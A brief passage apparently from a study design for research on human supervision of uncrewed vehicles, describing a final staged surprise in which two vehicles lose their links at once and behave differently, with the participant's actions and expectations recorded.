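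The staged surprise should come last. For example, two vehicles of different types could lose their links at the same time, so that one flies home and the other continues its route. The experimenter would record what the participant does about each vehicle, then immediately ask what she had expected them to do, before she sees where they went.
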